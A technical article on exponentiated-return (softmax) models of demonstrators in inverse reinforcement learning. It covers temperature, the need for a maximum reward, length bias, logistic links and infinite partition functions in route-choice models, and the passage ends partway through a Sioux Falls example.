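# Reward scale, temperature and boundedness in exponentiated-return models of demonstrators

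## How exponentiated return describes a demonstrator

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function, a numerical account of what someone wants, from that person's behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies the rewards and an algorithm searches for behaviour that maximises them. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) lists several uses of IRL, including a labour economist watching workers choose between job offers and an engineer recording expert pilots as they fly a helicopter. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) write that the largest published application they know of is a Google Maps model of route preferences with 360 million parameters, trained on 110 million trips.

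To infer reward from behaviour, an observer needs a rule for how reward produces behaviour. Many IRL methods assume that better behaviour is more likely, by a factor that grows exponentially with how much better it is. They use this rule instead of the simplest one, that people always do what is best for them, because a single mistake would refute the simplest rule. Models that use the exponential rule are called exponentiated-return models, and the person whose behaviour they describe is called the demonstrator.

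### States, actions and returns

A commuter goes home from the office each evening either by bus, which takes 30 minutes, or by tram, which takes 40. At any moment the commuter is in some *state* (at the office, at home) and picks an *action* (board the bus, board the tram). The *dynamics* give the probability of each next state after each action. For now, both vehicles always run on time, so every outcome is certain. Each step brings a *reward*, here −1 for every ten minutes of travel. A sequence of states and actions from start to end is a *trajectory*, and its *return* is the sum of the rewards along it. The return is −3 for an evening by bus and −4 for an evening by tram. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) defines the same ingredients in general form. It also includes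 a discount factor, which shrinks later rewards and isn't needed in this example.

The observer sees which vehicle the commuter boards, evening after evening. The −3 and the −4 are what the observer wants to find out.

### The optimality variable

One way to connect the two is to invent a coin. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, attaches to every step a yes-or-no variable O, the optimality variable, and lets the reward set the probability of "yes":

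p(O = 1 | s, a) = exp(r(s, a) / α)

Here s is the state, a is the action, r is the reward, and α is the *temperature*, which sets how noisy the demonstrator is. With α = 1, the coin for the bus comes up "yes" with probability exp(−3), about 5.0%, and the coin for the tram comes up "yes" with probability exp(−4), about 1.8%.

If someone with no preferences picks bus or tram at random on 10,000 evenings, and we discard every evening on which the coin came up "no", about 249 of 5,000 bus evenings and 92 of 5,000 tram evenings remain. The bus accounts for 73% of the remaining evenings. Under the model, the real commuter, who flips no coins, chooses in the same proportions, taking the bus with probability 73% and the tram with probability 27%.

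With several steps, the filter applies at each of them. Suppose trajectories last T steps and |A| actions are open at every step. Before any filtering, a person who picks at random produces the trajectory τ with probability

p(s₁) × Π p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) × (1/|A|)ᵀ

where Π multiplies over the steps. The first two factors are the trajectory's chance under the dynamics; call them D(τ). Each coin depends only on the state and action at its own step, so the chance that every coin along τ comes up "yes" is a product:

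exp(r(s₁, a₁)/α) × exp(r(s₂, a₂)/α) × … = exp(R(τ)/α)

where R(τ) is the return. Levine grants that the exponential may look "peculiar and arbitrary" at first, but this line shows what it is good for. Separate chances multiply and rewards add, and the exponential turns the one into the other.

The last step is Bayes' rule. Multiply the two expressions and divide by their total over all trajectories. The factor (1/|A|)ᵀ is the same everywhere and cancels, which leaves

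p(τ | O = 1 at every step) = D(τ) exp(R(τ)/α) / Z

with Z = Σ D(τ) exp(R(τ)/α), summed over trajectories. Z is the *partition function*. It turns a list of weights into probabilities that add up to one. When outcomes are certain, D(τ) is 1 for every trajectory the world permits and 0 for the rest, so Z is just the total of exp(return/α) over possible trajectories. For the commuter it is exp(−3) + exp(−4), or 0.068.

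Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had derived the formula for when outcomes are certain ten years earlier, without using coins. From all the distributions over paths that match the demonstrators' average features (miles on each type of road, number of left turns), they chose the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the one that spreads its probability as evenly as the match allows. This distribution gives each path a probability of exp(return)/Z.

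### The softmax and the log-odds

For a single choice with certain outcomes, the trajectory formula shrinks to the *softmax* over actions:

p(a | s) = exp(r(s, a)/α) / Σ exp(r(s, a′)/α)

where the sum runs over the available actions a′. Divide the probability of one action by that of another and the denominator drops out. Taking logarithms gives

log [p(a | s) / p(b | s)] = (r(s, a) − r(s, b)) / α

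The left side is the log-odds of a against b, which equal the reward gap divided by the temperature. For the commuter, the gap and the temperature are both 1, so the odds are e to 1, or 2.72 to 1, and the probabilities are 73% and 27%. At a temperature of 0.5 the commuter takes the bus on 88% of evenings, at 2 on 62%, and at 10 on 52%. As the temperature falls towards zero, the probability of taking the bus approaches 100%. Many papers use the *inverse temperature* β = 1/α instead, so a high β means a careful demonstrator.

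IRL uses the formula in reverse, to infer rewards from choices. If the demonstrator takes the bus on 73 evenings out of 100, the inferred reward gap is about 1 × α, so its size depends on the temperature α, which nobody has measured.

Adding an option lowers the probabilities of the existing ones but leaves the log-odds between any two of them unchanged. If a second tram line opens that is as slow as the first, the commuter's probability of taking the bus falls from 73% to 58%. The observer therefore has to know the full set of options. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) centre their account on this set in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. When a person compares two robot trajectories, the observer knows that the set contains only those two. When a person gives a demonstration, the observer has to guess the set, which contains every trajectory that person could have shown instead. The softmax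 is the same in both cases, and Jeon and colleagues point out that a wrong guess about the set can distort the inferred reward.

### Being "optimal" and being chosen

The bus now has two probabilities, 5.0% and 73%, which are easy to mix up because people often describe the exponential of reward as "the probability that the action is optimal". The 5.0% is p(O = 1 | bus), the chance that the coin comes up "yes" given that the commuter took the bus. The 73% is p(bus | O = 1), the chance that the commuter took the bus given a "yes". Only the second is a forecast of behaviour. The 5.0% for the bus and the 1.8% for the other vehicle need not add up to one, and someone who read them as forecasts would expect the commuter to take neither vehicle on 93% of evenings. Levine gives the same warning for the many-step case, where the quantity computed backwards from the last step is the probability of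 future "yes" outcomes, not a distribution over actions.

Given rewards of −3 and −4, the bus is certainly the better choice, so neither number is the probability that it is better. "Optimality" in "optimality variable" is only a label for the coin.

Getting from the first probability to the second takes Bayes' rule, which needs a baseline probability for each action before reward is considered. The derivation above used a uniform baseline. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) allows any baseline, multiplying each trajectory's baseline probability by exp(return/α) and dividing by Z. Levine remarks that assuming a uniform baseline loses no generality, because any other baseline can be included in the reward. That is harmless when planning a robot's actions, but it seems less so when inferring a person's values. Suppose the commuter boards the tram out of habit,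 with a baseline of 90% tram and 10% bus. The log-odds for the bus become 1 − log 9, about −1.2, so the commuter takes the bus on only 23% of evenings. An observer who assumes a uniform baseline would conclude that the commuter prefers the tram by 1.2 units, when the commuter actually prefers the bus by 1 unit.

### Three versions of the model

When a demonstrator faces several steps or uncertain outcomes, "probability proportional to the exponential of return" has three common interpretations.

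*Exact conditioning on O* uses the trajectory formula as derived, with D(τ) left in. The filter then selects for chance events as well as choices. If the bus sometimes gets stuck in traffic, those evenings fail the filter more often, so the bus looks more punctual in the evenings that pass than it really is. As Levine explains, this amounts to assuming that the demonstrator has some control over chance events, and it produces risk-seeking behaviour.

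The *Boltzmann-rational model* starts from Q⋆(s, a), the expected return of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The demonstrator picks actions with probability proportional to exp(β Q⋆(s, a)). The commuter therefore knows what each action is worth if all later actions are optimal, but chooses noisily. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) also gives this formula but calls β a "temperature", although a higher β means less noise. A reader moving between papers has to check whether a higher value of the parameter means more noise or less.

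The *maximum causal entropy model* gives the demonstrator a different objective: expected return plus α times the entropy of the policy at each step. The dynamics stay as they are, so the demonstrator gets no influence over luck. The solution is again a softmax, exp(Q(s, a)/α) divided by its total over actions, but with a "soft" Q that satisfies

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + expected V(s′), with V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/α)

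where s′ is the next state. The commuter shows that the objective and the softmax fit together. Always taking the bus scores −3 with no entropy. Tossing a fair coin scores −3.5 plus 0.69 of entropy, or −2.81. The 73–27 split scores −3.27 plus 0.58, or −2.69, and no other split does better. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) describes how this version relates to exact conditioning: practical algorithms hold the dynamics fixed and optimise only the policy.

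For one choice with certain outcomes and a uniform baseline, all three versions give each option a probability of exp(r/α) divided by the sum over all options, and the commuter takes the bus 73% of the time. For longer trajectories with certain outcomes and no discounting, Gleave and Toyer prove that the maximum causal entropy model still gives exp(return/α)/Z (they set α to 1), which is exact conditioning. The Boltzmann-rational model can give different probabilities. Ziebart and colleagues draw three equally good paths from A to B, two of which share their first step. The path formula gives each path one third. The Boltzmann-rational model gives each of the two equally good first steps a probability of one half, so the lone path gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. The soft Q gives each path one third because it values a state with two equally good continuations α log 2 more than a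 state with one, which makes the shared first step twice as likely. The paths branch differently from B to A, so the Boltzmann-rational probabilities are different in that direction.

Ziebart and colleagues compared the path formula with the action-level softmax using GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered over 100,000 miles on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. They trained both models and tested them on 7,403 held-out trips. The most likely route under the path formula shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, against 77.3% for the action-level softmax. The average log probability of the real routes was −6.85 against −7.91, so the path formula made a typical route nearly three times as probable. Some of that advantage may come from restricting the path model to a fixed class of reasonably good routes. The test also measured only route prediction,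 and a model can predict routes well and still be wrong about what drivers care about.

### What the noise stands for

The commuter takes the slower tram on 27 evenings in a hundred, and the formula does not explain why. Rawat and Rust find different explanations in different literatures. In economics, the commuter makes no mistake. Each option carries a private extra reward that the observer cannot see (rain at the bus stop, a friend on the tram). If these extras follow a particular bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the softmax follows exactly, and the spread of the extras acts as the temperature. The Boltzmann-rational model treats the tram evenings as errors of optimisation. Taken literally, the entropy bonus means that the commuter likes randomness, and Rawat and Rust doubt that people do. Skalse and Abate offer a more charitable interpretation, in which someone with limited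 attention may avoid plans that a single slip would ruin, such as a fast route with tight connections, and the bonus roughly captures that caution.

Jeon and colleagues add a derivation from "satisficing", which means settling for good enough. Among all ways of choosing whose expected reward falls short of the best by a given amount, the softmax has the greatest entropy, and a larger shortfall means a lower β. *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference* (2025), a tutorial on robot control, instead adopts the exponential form because it gives a simple and practical procedure.

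These explanations give identical percentages for one choice at one temperature, so the observer cannot tell from the percentages which is right. The answer still affects what the observer should conclude. A helpful assistant would steer the commuter to the bus if the tram evenings are errors, but it should leave the commuter alone if they reflect rain and friends.

### What the model takes for granted

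The coin's probability of "yes", exp(r/α), can be at most 1, so no reward can be above zero. A ride the commuter enjoys, worth +1 at a temperature of 1, would require a probability of about 2.72. The usual remedy is to subtract the maximum reward, or another large enough constant, from every reward, as *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) does. This requires rewards to have a maximum.

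The temperature, α, is also a single fixed number. It stays the same whether the commuter is alert or exhausted, and whether the choice is between bus and tram or between jobs. The same value is often used for many different people.

Finally, these models usually attribute the demonstrator's errors to the choice of action rather than to false beliefs. The commuter knows that the bus takes 30 minutes and the tram 40, and sometimes boards the tram anyway. A commuter who mistakenly believes the tram is faster will board it on most evenings, and an observer using the softmax will infer a preference for trams.

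## Why rewards need a maximum, and what subtracting it changes

The optimality variable has a valid probability distribution only if no reward is above zero. Levine offers two solutions, which are interchangeable when every trajectory has the same length but give different predictions when the demonstrator can choose when to stop.

### Levine's two replies

Levine argues in a footnote that requiring rewards never to be positive is a weak condition. If rewards have an upper bound, subtracting the maximum from all of them gives an "exactly equivalent" reward that meets it. If an enjoyable bus ride is worth +1 and the tram 0, subtracting 1 gives 0 and −1. At a temperature of 1, the coin then comes up "yes" every time for the bus and 37% of the time for the tram.

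The other reply, Levine's, is to replace the coin's probability with a *factor*, a non-negative number that multiplies a trajectory's weight. This works because the model uses only evenings on which the coin came up "yes", so the probability of "no" never enters a forecast. The factor is exp(r) for "yes" and 0 for "no", and it may exceed 1 because the partition function Z turns the weights into probabilities. One can then delete the optimality variable and attach exp(r) directly to each state and action, as Ziebart did in 2010. Levine keeps the variable for clarity and calls the choice between the two forms a notational convenience.

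### Why the constant usually cancels

Suppose every trajectory lasts T steps and we subtract a constant c from the reward at each step. The weight of a trajectory with return R becomes

exp((R − cT)/α) = exp(R/α) × exp(−cT/α)

The last factor is the same for every trajectory. It multiplies each weight and also Z, so it cancels.

With the original rewards of −3 for the bus and −4 for the tram, about 249 of 5,000 random bus evenings and 92 of 5,000 random tram evenings passed the filter. Subtracting the maximum, −3, from both rewards changes them to 0 and −1. Now all 5,000 bus evenings pass, along with 1,839 tram evenings, and the bus still accounts for 73% of them. The bus's "probability of optimality" has risen from 5% to 100%, although the commuter hasn't changed. Adding a different constant could have given any other positive probability up to 100%. We can therefore infer what the commuter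 wants only from the ratio between the two options, which stays at 2.72, and not from the absolute probability.

For the same reason, an observer cannot use exp(r) alone as the likelihood of what the commuter did. An observer who did so and saw the commuter choose the bus would raise their estimate of the bus's reward to zero, where exp(r) is largest, and would learn nothing about the tram. Dividing by Z makes the likelihood depend on how the bus's reward compares with the tram's.

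The constant does matter to anyone who uses the "no" outcomes. Among the evenings that fail the filter, the bus accounts for 49% under the original rewards and none after we subtract the maximum. Kobayashi and Yoshizawa (2021), in *Optimization Algorithm for Feedback and Feedforward Policies towards Robot Control*, trained a robot controller to move towards behaviour conditioned on "yes" and away from behaviour conditioned on "no". Their formula for the "no" behaviour contains the highest attainable value, which they describe as "generally unknown", so they multiply the training objective by an expression that removes this constant. That expression varies with the state, so multiplying by it also changes how much each state counts in training. *Weber-Fechner Law in Temporal Difference learning derived from Control as Inference* (2024) has the same problem, because its two optimality probabilities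 cannot be computed without knowing the upper bound.

### When the demonstrator can stop early

A visitor to a public garden gets a reward of +1 for every step spent inside and chooses between a visit of 2 steps and one of 5, so the returns are 2 and 5. At a temperature of 1, the odds for the longer visit are exp(3) to 1, or about 20 to 1, so the visitor chooses it on about 95% of days.

These rewards are positive, so there is no valid coin. Subtracting the maximum, 1, from every step makes both returns zero, and the odds become even. The subtraction cost the long visit 5 and the short visit 2. In general,

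log-odds of long against short = [(difference in return) − c × (difference in length)] / α

Any c of 1 or more gives a valid coin. With c = 2, the returns are −2 for the short visit and −5 for the long one, so the odds are 20 to 1 in favor of leaving early. No value of c in this range recovers the original forecast.

Any model built from real probabilities, exponential or not, penalises long trajectories unless every trajectory has the same number of coins, because each extra step adds a coin and an extra coin can only lower the chance that all of them come up "yes". Levine's claim of exact equivalence is correct in Levine's setting, where all trajectories last T steps. When lengths differ, the unnormalised factor still gives odds of 20 to 1 for the long visit, while subtracting the maximum gives even odds.

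The uniform baseline can similarly penalize longer visits. If a visitor decides at random after each step whether to stay or leave, they complete the 5-step visit an eighth as often as the 2-step visit, because it takes three more decisions. Including that baseline reduces the odds for the long visit from 20 to 1 to about 2.5 to 1, even with nothing subtracted from the rewards. This is equivalent to subtracting α log 2, or 0.69, from the reward for each extra step.

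### Padding the short trajectories

We can fix this by giving every trajectory the same length. A visitor who leaves after 2 steps spends the other 3 in an *absorbing state*, which no action can leave, with a reward of 0 per step. The returns are still 2 and 5. If we now subtract 1 from the reward at every step, including those in the absorbing state, the short visit scores −3, the long visit scores 0, and the odds return to 20 to 1. The absorbing state has to be shifted too, because if its reward stays at 0, both visits score 0 and the odds are even again.

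The absorbing state should offer a single action, because the entropy bonus in the maximum causal entropy model would otherwise reward meaningless choices there. Trajectories must also have a last step, because endless padding can push the shifted returns to minus infinity, which is part of the wider problem of infinite sums over trajectories.

Padding also requires the observer to assign a value to time outside the garden, and setting it to zero is an assumption about what the visitor does there. If the visitor would otherwise be at a café that is also worth +1 per step, the model should predict no preference for long visits. The observer can therefore infer from long visits only how much better the garden is than whatever comes after it.

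Discounting introduces an absorbing state even when the demonstrator cannot choose to stop. Levine treats a discount factor γ as a probability of 1 − γ, at each step, of entering an absorbing state with zero reward. In the maximum causal entropy model with no final step, subtracting c from the reward lowers the value of every state by c/(1 − γ), and this shift cancels in the policy. Under exact conditioning it does not cancel, because conditioning also favors trajectories that end early by chance.

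Suppose γ = 0.9, the temperature is 1, and two actions have the same immediate reward but lead to futures worth −1 and −2. Under exact conditioning, each future has value log(0.9 × exp(V) + 0.1), where V is its worth and the 0.1 comes from the absorbing state. The two values differ by 0.66, but by only 0.01 if we lower the worth of both futures by 5. Most trajectories that pass the filter then end immediately, so what would have happened later barely affects the choice. Subtracting a large enough constant therefore makes the demonstrator in the model almost indifferent to the future. In the maximum causal entropy model, the difference is 0.9 both before and after the subtraction.

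### Learned rewards that can have only one sign

A related bias appears in *adversarial imitation learning*, in which a classifier is trained to distinguish a learner's behaviour from the demonstrator's, and the learner is rewarded for behaviour that the classifier attributes to the demonstrator. Let D be the probability that the classifier assigns to the behaviour being the demonstrator's. A reward of −log(1 − D) is always positive, and a reward of log D is always negative. When the learner imitates perfectly and the classifier cannot tell the two apart, D is 0.5, and these rewards are +0.69 and −0.69 per step. The positive reward therefore still gives the learner a reason to prolong the episode, and the negative reward a reason to end it, whatever the demonstrator did.

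*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls these tendencies *survival bias* and *termination bias*, and argues that rewards that can be positive or negative avoid both. The sum of the two expressions above, log D − log(1 − D), is one such reward and equals zero when D is 0.5.

The bias is easy to miss because it sometimes helps. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for reward learning and imitation, reports that many implementations wrongly give terminal states a value of zero. It adapts two tests from Kostrikov and colleagues in which the agent can alternate between two states until time runs out or move to a third state that ends the episode. Every step is worth +1 in the first test and −1 in the second. An algorithm that has learned only negative rewards will end the episode at once, which is wrong in the first test and right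 in the second. Someone who ran only the second test would conclude that the algorithm had learned the task.

Subtracting the maximum makes every reward zero or negative. Without padding, it therefore builds termination bias into the model of the demonstrator.

### When the rewards are what we want to find

So far the maximum has been a known number, but in inverse reinforcement learning the observer has to estimate the rewards, and their maximum changes with the estimates. Gleave and Toyer describe the usual procedure for a reward that is a weighted sum of features. The observer computes the policy that follows from the current weights, compares its average features with the demonstrator's, adjusts the weights to narrow the gap, and repeats. Each adjustment can change both the highest reward and the state that has it.

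With a fixed number of steps, as in Gleave and Toyer's main derivation, the observer can ignore this. The constant cancels at every round, so nobody has to calculate it. With visits of different lengths, the constant can ruin the inference. Suppose the observer sees long visits on 95% of days and wants to find the garden's reward per step, g. There are three cases, all at a temperature of 1:

- With no subtraction, or with padding and a shift that includes the outside, the log-odds are 3g. The observed log-odds are 3, so the observer correctly infers that g = 1.
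- If the observer subtracts the current maximum without padding, each garden step is worth g − g = 0 whenever g is positive. The forecast is 50% for every such g, and the data cannot say which is right.
- If the observer subtracts a constant c chosen in advance, again without padding, the log-odds are 3(g − c). An exact fit requires g = c + 1, which breaks the rule that no reward may exceed c. The best permitted fit is g = c, so the observer "discovers" the number that they put in.

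This matters for inferring values because people often show what they care about by how long they spend on it. In the second and third cases, the fitted model predicts as many short visits as long ones, although the visitor nearly always stays.

Some rewards have no maximum, such as one that rises steadily with wealth, and Levine's first reply does not apply to them. The unnormalised factor is still defined for any single trajectory, but its total over all trajectories may be infinite.

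### Linear and logistic links

The exponential is one of several ways to turn a reward into the probability of a "yes". An older method uses a straight line. Cooper (2013), in *A Method for Using Belief Networks as Influence Diagrams*, which dates from 1988, converts a decision problem into a question about probabilities by setting

p(yes) = (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

Rescaling rewards linearly into probabilities requires a lower bound as well as an upper one. In Cooper's example, the first action is worth 4 if a hidden condition is present and −1 if it is absent, while the second is worth −3 if it is present and 7 if it is absent. Adding 3 and dividing by 10 turns these values into probabilities of 0.7, 0.2, 0 and 1. On the available evidence, the condition is present with probability 0.62, so the first action has a 51% chance of a "yes" and the second has 38%. Reversing the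 rescaling gives the first action an expected value of 10 × 0.51 − 3, or 2.1, which matches the direct calculation. Because the rescaling is linear, the action with the highest chance of a "yes" always has the highest expected value. Exponentiating the values after subtracting the maximum does not guarantee this. In the example, it gives the first action a 3% chance of a "yes" and the second 38%, because the outcome worth 7 dominates the average.

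*Decision Making Using Probabilistic Inference Methods* (2013) rescales values to lie between 0 and 1 in the same way. *Probabilistic Inference in Influence Diagrams* (2013) points out that Cooper's transformation applies only when the problem has a single value to maximise. Using a separate coin for each of several rewards would give the wrong answer, because probabilities multiply while rewards add. For example, rewards of 0.5 and 0.5 have the same sum as rewards of 0.9 and 0.1, but the first pair's product is 0.25 and the second's is 0.09.

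Toussaint and Storkey (2006), in *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes*, solved this by flipping a single coin at a randomly chosen time. They rescaled rewards to between 0 and 1 and chose step t with probability (1 − γ)γᵗ, so the chance of a "yes" is exactly (1 − γ) times the expected discounted return. In the two-step example, choosing either step with equal probability correctly gives both sequences a 50% chance of a "yes". On a 100-by-100 maze where one move in five went astray at random, their method found the same policy as two standard planning algorithms in the states the agent was likely to visit.

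Toussaint and Storkey wanted the best policy, while an observer wants to forecast imperfect behaviour. If we apply Cooper's line to the commuter and condition on a "yes", the upper bound on reward cancels but the lower bound remains, so the forecast depends on the worst journey in town. The model predicts that the commuter takes the bus on 54% of evenings if the worst possible reward is −10, and on 67% if it is −5. Someone fitting this model would have to know how bad the worst option is, even if the commuter never considers it.

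The *logistic function*, 1/(1 + exp(−r)), needs neither bound. It lies between 0 and 1 for every reward, behaves like the exponential when rewards are very negative, and levels off near 1 when they are high. For two options, the softmax is a logistic function of the difference in reward, but here the function applies to each reward separately. With rewards of −3 and −4, a logistic coin at a temperature of 1 predicts the bus on 72.5% of evenings, close to the exponential's 73%. Adding 7 to both rewards, which makes them 4 and 3, lowers the logistic forecast to 51% and leaves the exponential forecast unchanged. The position of zero matters under the logistic function because the commuter hardly distinguishes between two options with high rewards.

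A logistic coin at every step also penalises length. In the garden, each step has a 73% chance of a "yes", and the odds are about 2.6 to 1 for the short visit, although every step is pleasant. With padding, each step outside has a 50% chance of a "yes", and the odds become 3.1 to 1 for the long visit. The logistic link keeps the coin valid without a maximum, but it no longer guarantees that two trajectories of the same length and return have the same weight, which is the property that made the exponential useful.

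### Piray's comparison of the exponential and the logistic

Piray (2026), in *Not all uncertainty is alike*, compared the two links in simulations where an agent repeatedly chose among four options. The options' average rewards were hidden and drifted over time, and each choice revealed only a noisy reward from the option chosen. The agent had to balance taking the option that looked best against checking the others. Piray calls the drift *volatility* and the noise *stochasticity*. Checking an option is useful when its average reward has drifted, but less so when each observation is mostly noise.

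The agent knew both variances for every option and updated its estimates accordingly. Piray derived one decision rule from a logistic optimality variable and another from an exponential one. Both rules add an exploration bonus to each option's estimated reward and pick the option with the highest total. A third rule has no exploration bonus and picks the option with the highest estimated reward. Each rule ran in 1,000 simulations of 200 steps, with a discount factor of 0.95. The score is *regret*, the discounted reward lost compared with always choosing the best option.

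| Regime | Drift variance | Noise variance | Exponential | Logistic | Never explore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 1 or 4 | 9 or 25 | 163.81 | 39.18 | 59.47 |
| Noise differs | 4 | 9 or 900 | 196.91 | 74.04 | 84.53 |
| Drift differs | 1 or 100 | 25 | 551.35 | 103.30 | 323.29 |

The exponential rule did worse than never exploring in all three regimes, and the logistic rule did best. The average rewards started at random values around zero, so exp(r) was often above 1. Piray nevertheless calls this "harmless for the inference itself", which is algebraically correct. Subtracting a constant from every reward would leave the exponential rule unchanged, because all the options have the same sequence of steps.

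With the exponential, the bonus for an option is the agent's current uncertainty about it, measured as a variance, divided by 1 − γ. The bonus is the same whether the uncertainty comes from drift, which is worth checking, or from noisy observations, which are less informative. Piray attributes this to the shape of the exponential. When the agent averages exp(r) over the noise in an observation, the noise contributes a constant factor, which cancels, and the drift in future steps cancels in the same way. With the logistic, both affect the bonus, because noise weakens the link between an option's average reward and a "yes", and drift shortens the agent's planning horizon.

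The size of the bonus probably matters too. With γ = 0.95, the exponential rule multiplies the variance by 20. At the first choice in the mixed regime, an option with a drift variance of 1 has a total variance of 26 and gets a bonus of 520, although average rewards typically lie within about 5 of zero. The logistic rule gives the same option a bonus of about 3 when the noise variance is 9. Piray fixed the exponential rule's temperature at 1. A higher temperature α would divide the bonus by α, and a very high one would turn the exponential rule into the rule that never explores. The temperature therefore affects whether the exponential rule performs worse than the rule that never explores, but not whether it can distinguish drift from noise.

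Piray derived the exponential rule exactly from its assumptions but used nine approximations to derive the logistic rule, so some of the logistic rule's success may come from the approximations. They seem to do little harm. With two options, where Piray could compute the best possible policy, the logistic rule's regret was statistically indistinguishable from the optimum in all six configurations. Separately, *What Information Buys in Active Inference* proves that the regret of control as inference without an exploration bonus can grow in proportion to the number of episodes.

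None of this tests reward inference. Piray's agents knew how rewards arose and tried to earn them, and no observer tried to work out what an agent wanted. How much reward a rule earns also doesn't show how well it describes people, because people may explore badly. To choose between the links as models of demonstrators, a researcher would have to fit each one to some of people's choices and compare how well they predict the rest, as Ziebart and colleagues did with taxi routes.

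## When the sum over trajectories is infinite

Treating exp(r) as a weight removes the need for a maximum reward, but the weights must still have a finite sum, Z. Dividing them by an infinite Z would give every trajectory a probability of zero. Z is finite if there are finitely many trajectories and their returns are finite. It can be infinite when there are infinitely many trajectories, either because actions vary continuously or because trajectories have no maximum length.

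The sum over trajectories can be infinite even when the reward has a maximum. Suppose a demonstrator has to name a whole number, and every number earns a reward of 0. The maximum reward is 0, so the optimality variable is valid, but each number has a weight of exp(0) = 1, and there are infinitely many numbers, so the weights sum to infinity.

A finite total does not require a maximum either. Suppose the action is a number a above 0 and up to 1, with reward −0.5 log a. The reward rises without limit as a approaches zero, so subtracting a constant cannot make the coin valid. At a temperature of 1, however, the weight is 1/√a, and its total is

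∫₀¹ a^(−1/2) da = 2

The model then makes ordinary forecasts, such as a 10% chance of a number below 0.01. At a temperature of 0.5, the weight becomes 1/a and the total is infinite. This happens because a lower temperature puts more weight on the highest rewards, and rewards here have no upper bound.

### Loops

Suppose the public garden has no closing time. After each step the visitor either stays for another, worth c, or leaves, worth 0. At a temperature of 1, a visit of n steps has weight exp(nc), so

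Z = 1 + exp(c) + exp(2c) + … = 1/(1 − exp(c)), provided that c is below 0

If c is zero or positive, the sum is infinite.

Now suppose two footpaths lead out from the gate and back to it, each with reward c. There are 2ⁿ different visits of n steps, so Z is the sum of the powers of 2 exp(c), which is finite only if c is below −log 2, or about −0.69. When c is −0.8, each extra step multiplies the combined weight of the visits by 0.90, Z is 9.9, and the average visit lasts about 9 steps. When c is −0.5, Z is infinite, even though every step has a negative reward and leaving has a reward of zero.

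Raising the temperature can also make Z infinite. At a temperature of 2, the multiplier for two footpaths at −0.8 is 1.34, up from 0.90 at a temperature of 1. The maximum causal entropy model explains this through its entropy bonus. Choosing at random between two equal footpaths adds a bonus of α log 2 per step, which is 0.69 at a temperature of 1 and 1.39 at a temperature of 2. When the bonus exceeds the penalty of 0.8, the visitor in the model does best by never leaving.

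Planning without noise requires a weaker condition. Zimmermann and Frejinger (2020), in *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior*, point out that a shortest-path problem is well defined as long as no loop has a negative total cost. Even a tiny cost per loop then keeps a traveller from repeating it. With noise, the cost must also outweigh the attraction of having several loops to choose from, which Knies, Lorca and Melo (2021), in *A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion*, call "an intrinsic taste for plentiful options".

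Ziebart and colleagues noted in 2008 that Z can be infinite even when all rewards are negative. *Towards Sample-Efficiency and Generalization of Transfer and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 literature review, nevertheless describes Z as a function that "always converges". Whether Z converges still matters for new methods, since *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the same sum of exp(return) over trajectories.

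### The condition for a whole network

Transport researchers use the same model to study route choice, under the name *recursive logit*. The traveller picks one road at a time until they reach the destination, the outcome of each move is certain, and there is no discounting. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) shows that recursive logit and maximum-entropy IRL use the same recursion, and that both need rewards that rule out "infinitely attractive cycles".

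Let z(k) be the total weight of all routes from place k to the destination. Every route begins with a single move, so z(k) is the sum, over the places a that the traveller can reach next, of the weight of the move times z(a). If we collect the weights exp(r(k, a)/α) in a matrix M, with 0 where no road exists, this becomes

z = Mz + b

where b is 1 at the destination and 0 everywhere else. Substituting the equation into itself repeatedly gives

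z = b + Mb + M²b + M³b + …

The term Mⁿb contains the routes with exactly n moves. The textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) uses the same matrix powers to add up all routes, including those with cycles.

The sum is finite if the *spectral radius* of M, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1. The spectral radius is the factor by which the powers of M eventually grow or shrink with each multiplication. For the garden with two footpaths, that factor is 2 exp(c/α), as before.

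Software that solves z = Mz + b directly can fail to detect that the sum is infinite. At a temperature of 2, the equation for the two footpaths still has a solution, z = 1/(1 − 1.34), or about −2.9. This number is meaningless because a sum of positive weights cannot be negative.

In some models, the sum is infinite for every parameter value. In *Equilibrium-Constrained Estimation of Recursive Logit Choice Models*, Tran, Mai and Ha (2025) construct a network that amounts to a square with a park on one side and a market on the other. From the square, a traveller can walk to either place, then return or go on to the destination. The sum is finite only if the weights of the two round trips add up to less than 1. Suppose the model gives each walk to or from the park a reward of x and each walk to or from the market a reward of −x. The round trips then weigh exp(2x) and exp(−2x), which add up to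 at least 2 for every x. The model therefore gives no usable estimate of x, however many trips are observed.

### Sioux Falls and Yokohama

Even when the true rewards give a finite total, an observer may fail to find them. The usual procedure starts with a guess at the rewards, computes the total z, checks how probable the guess makes the observed routes, and then improves the guess. If any guess makes z infinite, the procedure can't compute those probabilities or use them to improve the guess.

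Oyama (2023), in *Capturing positive network attributes during the estimation of recursive logit models*, tested this on simulated trips through the road network of Sioux Falls. Each road's reward depended on its length and capacity, and U-turns carried a fixed penalty of 10. In one test, length and capacity both lowered the reward, and the ordinary model recovered the true values. In another, the reward per unit of length was −2.5 plus 2.0 times the road's capacity as a share of the largest capacity in the network. Even the road with the largest capacity therefore had a negative reward, −0.5 per unit of length.

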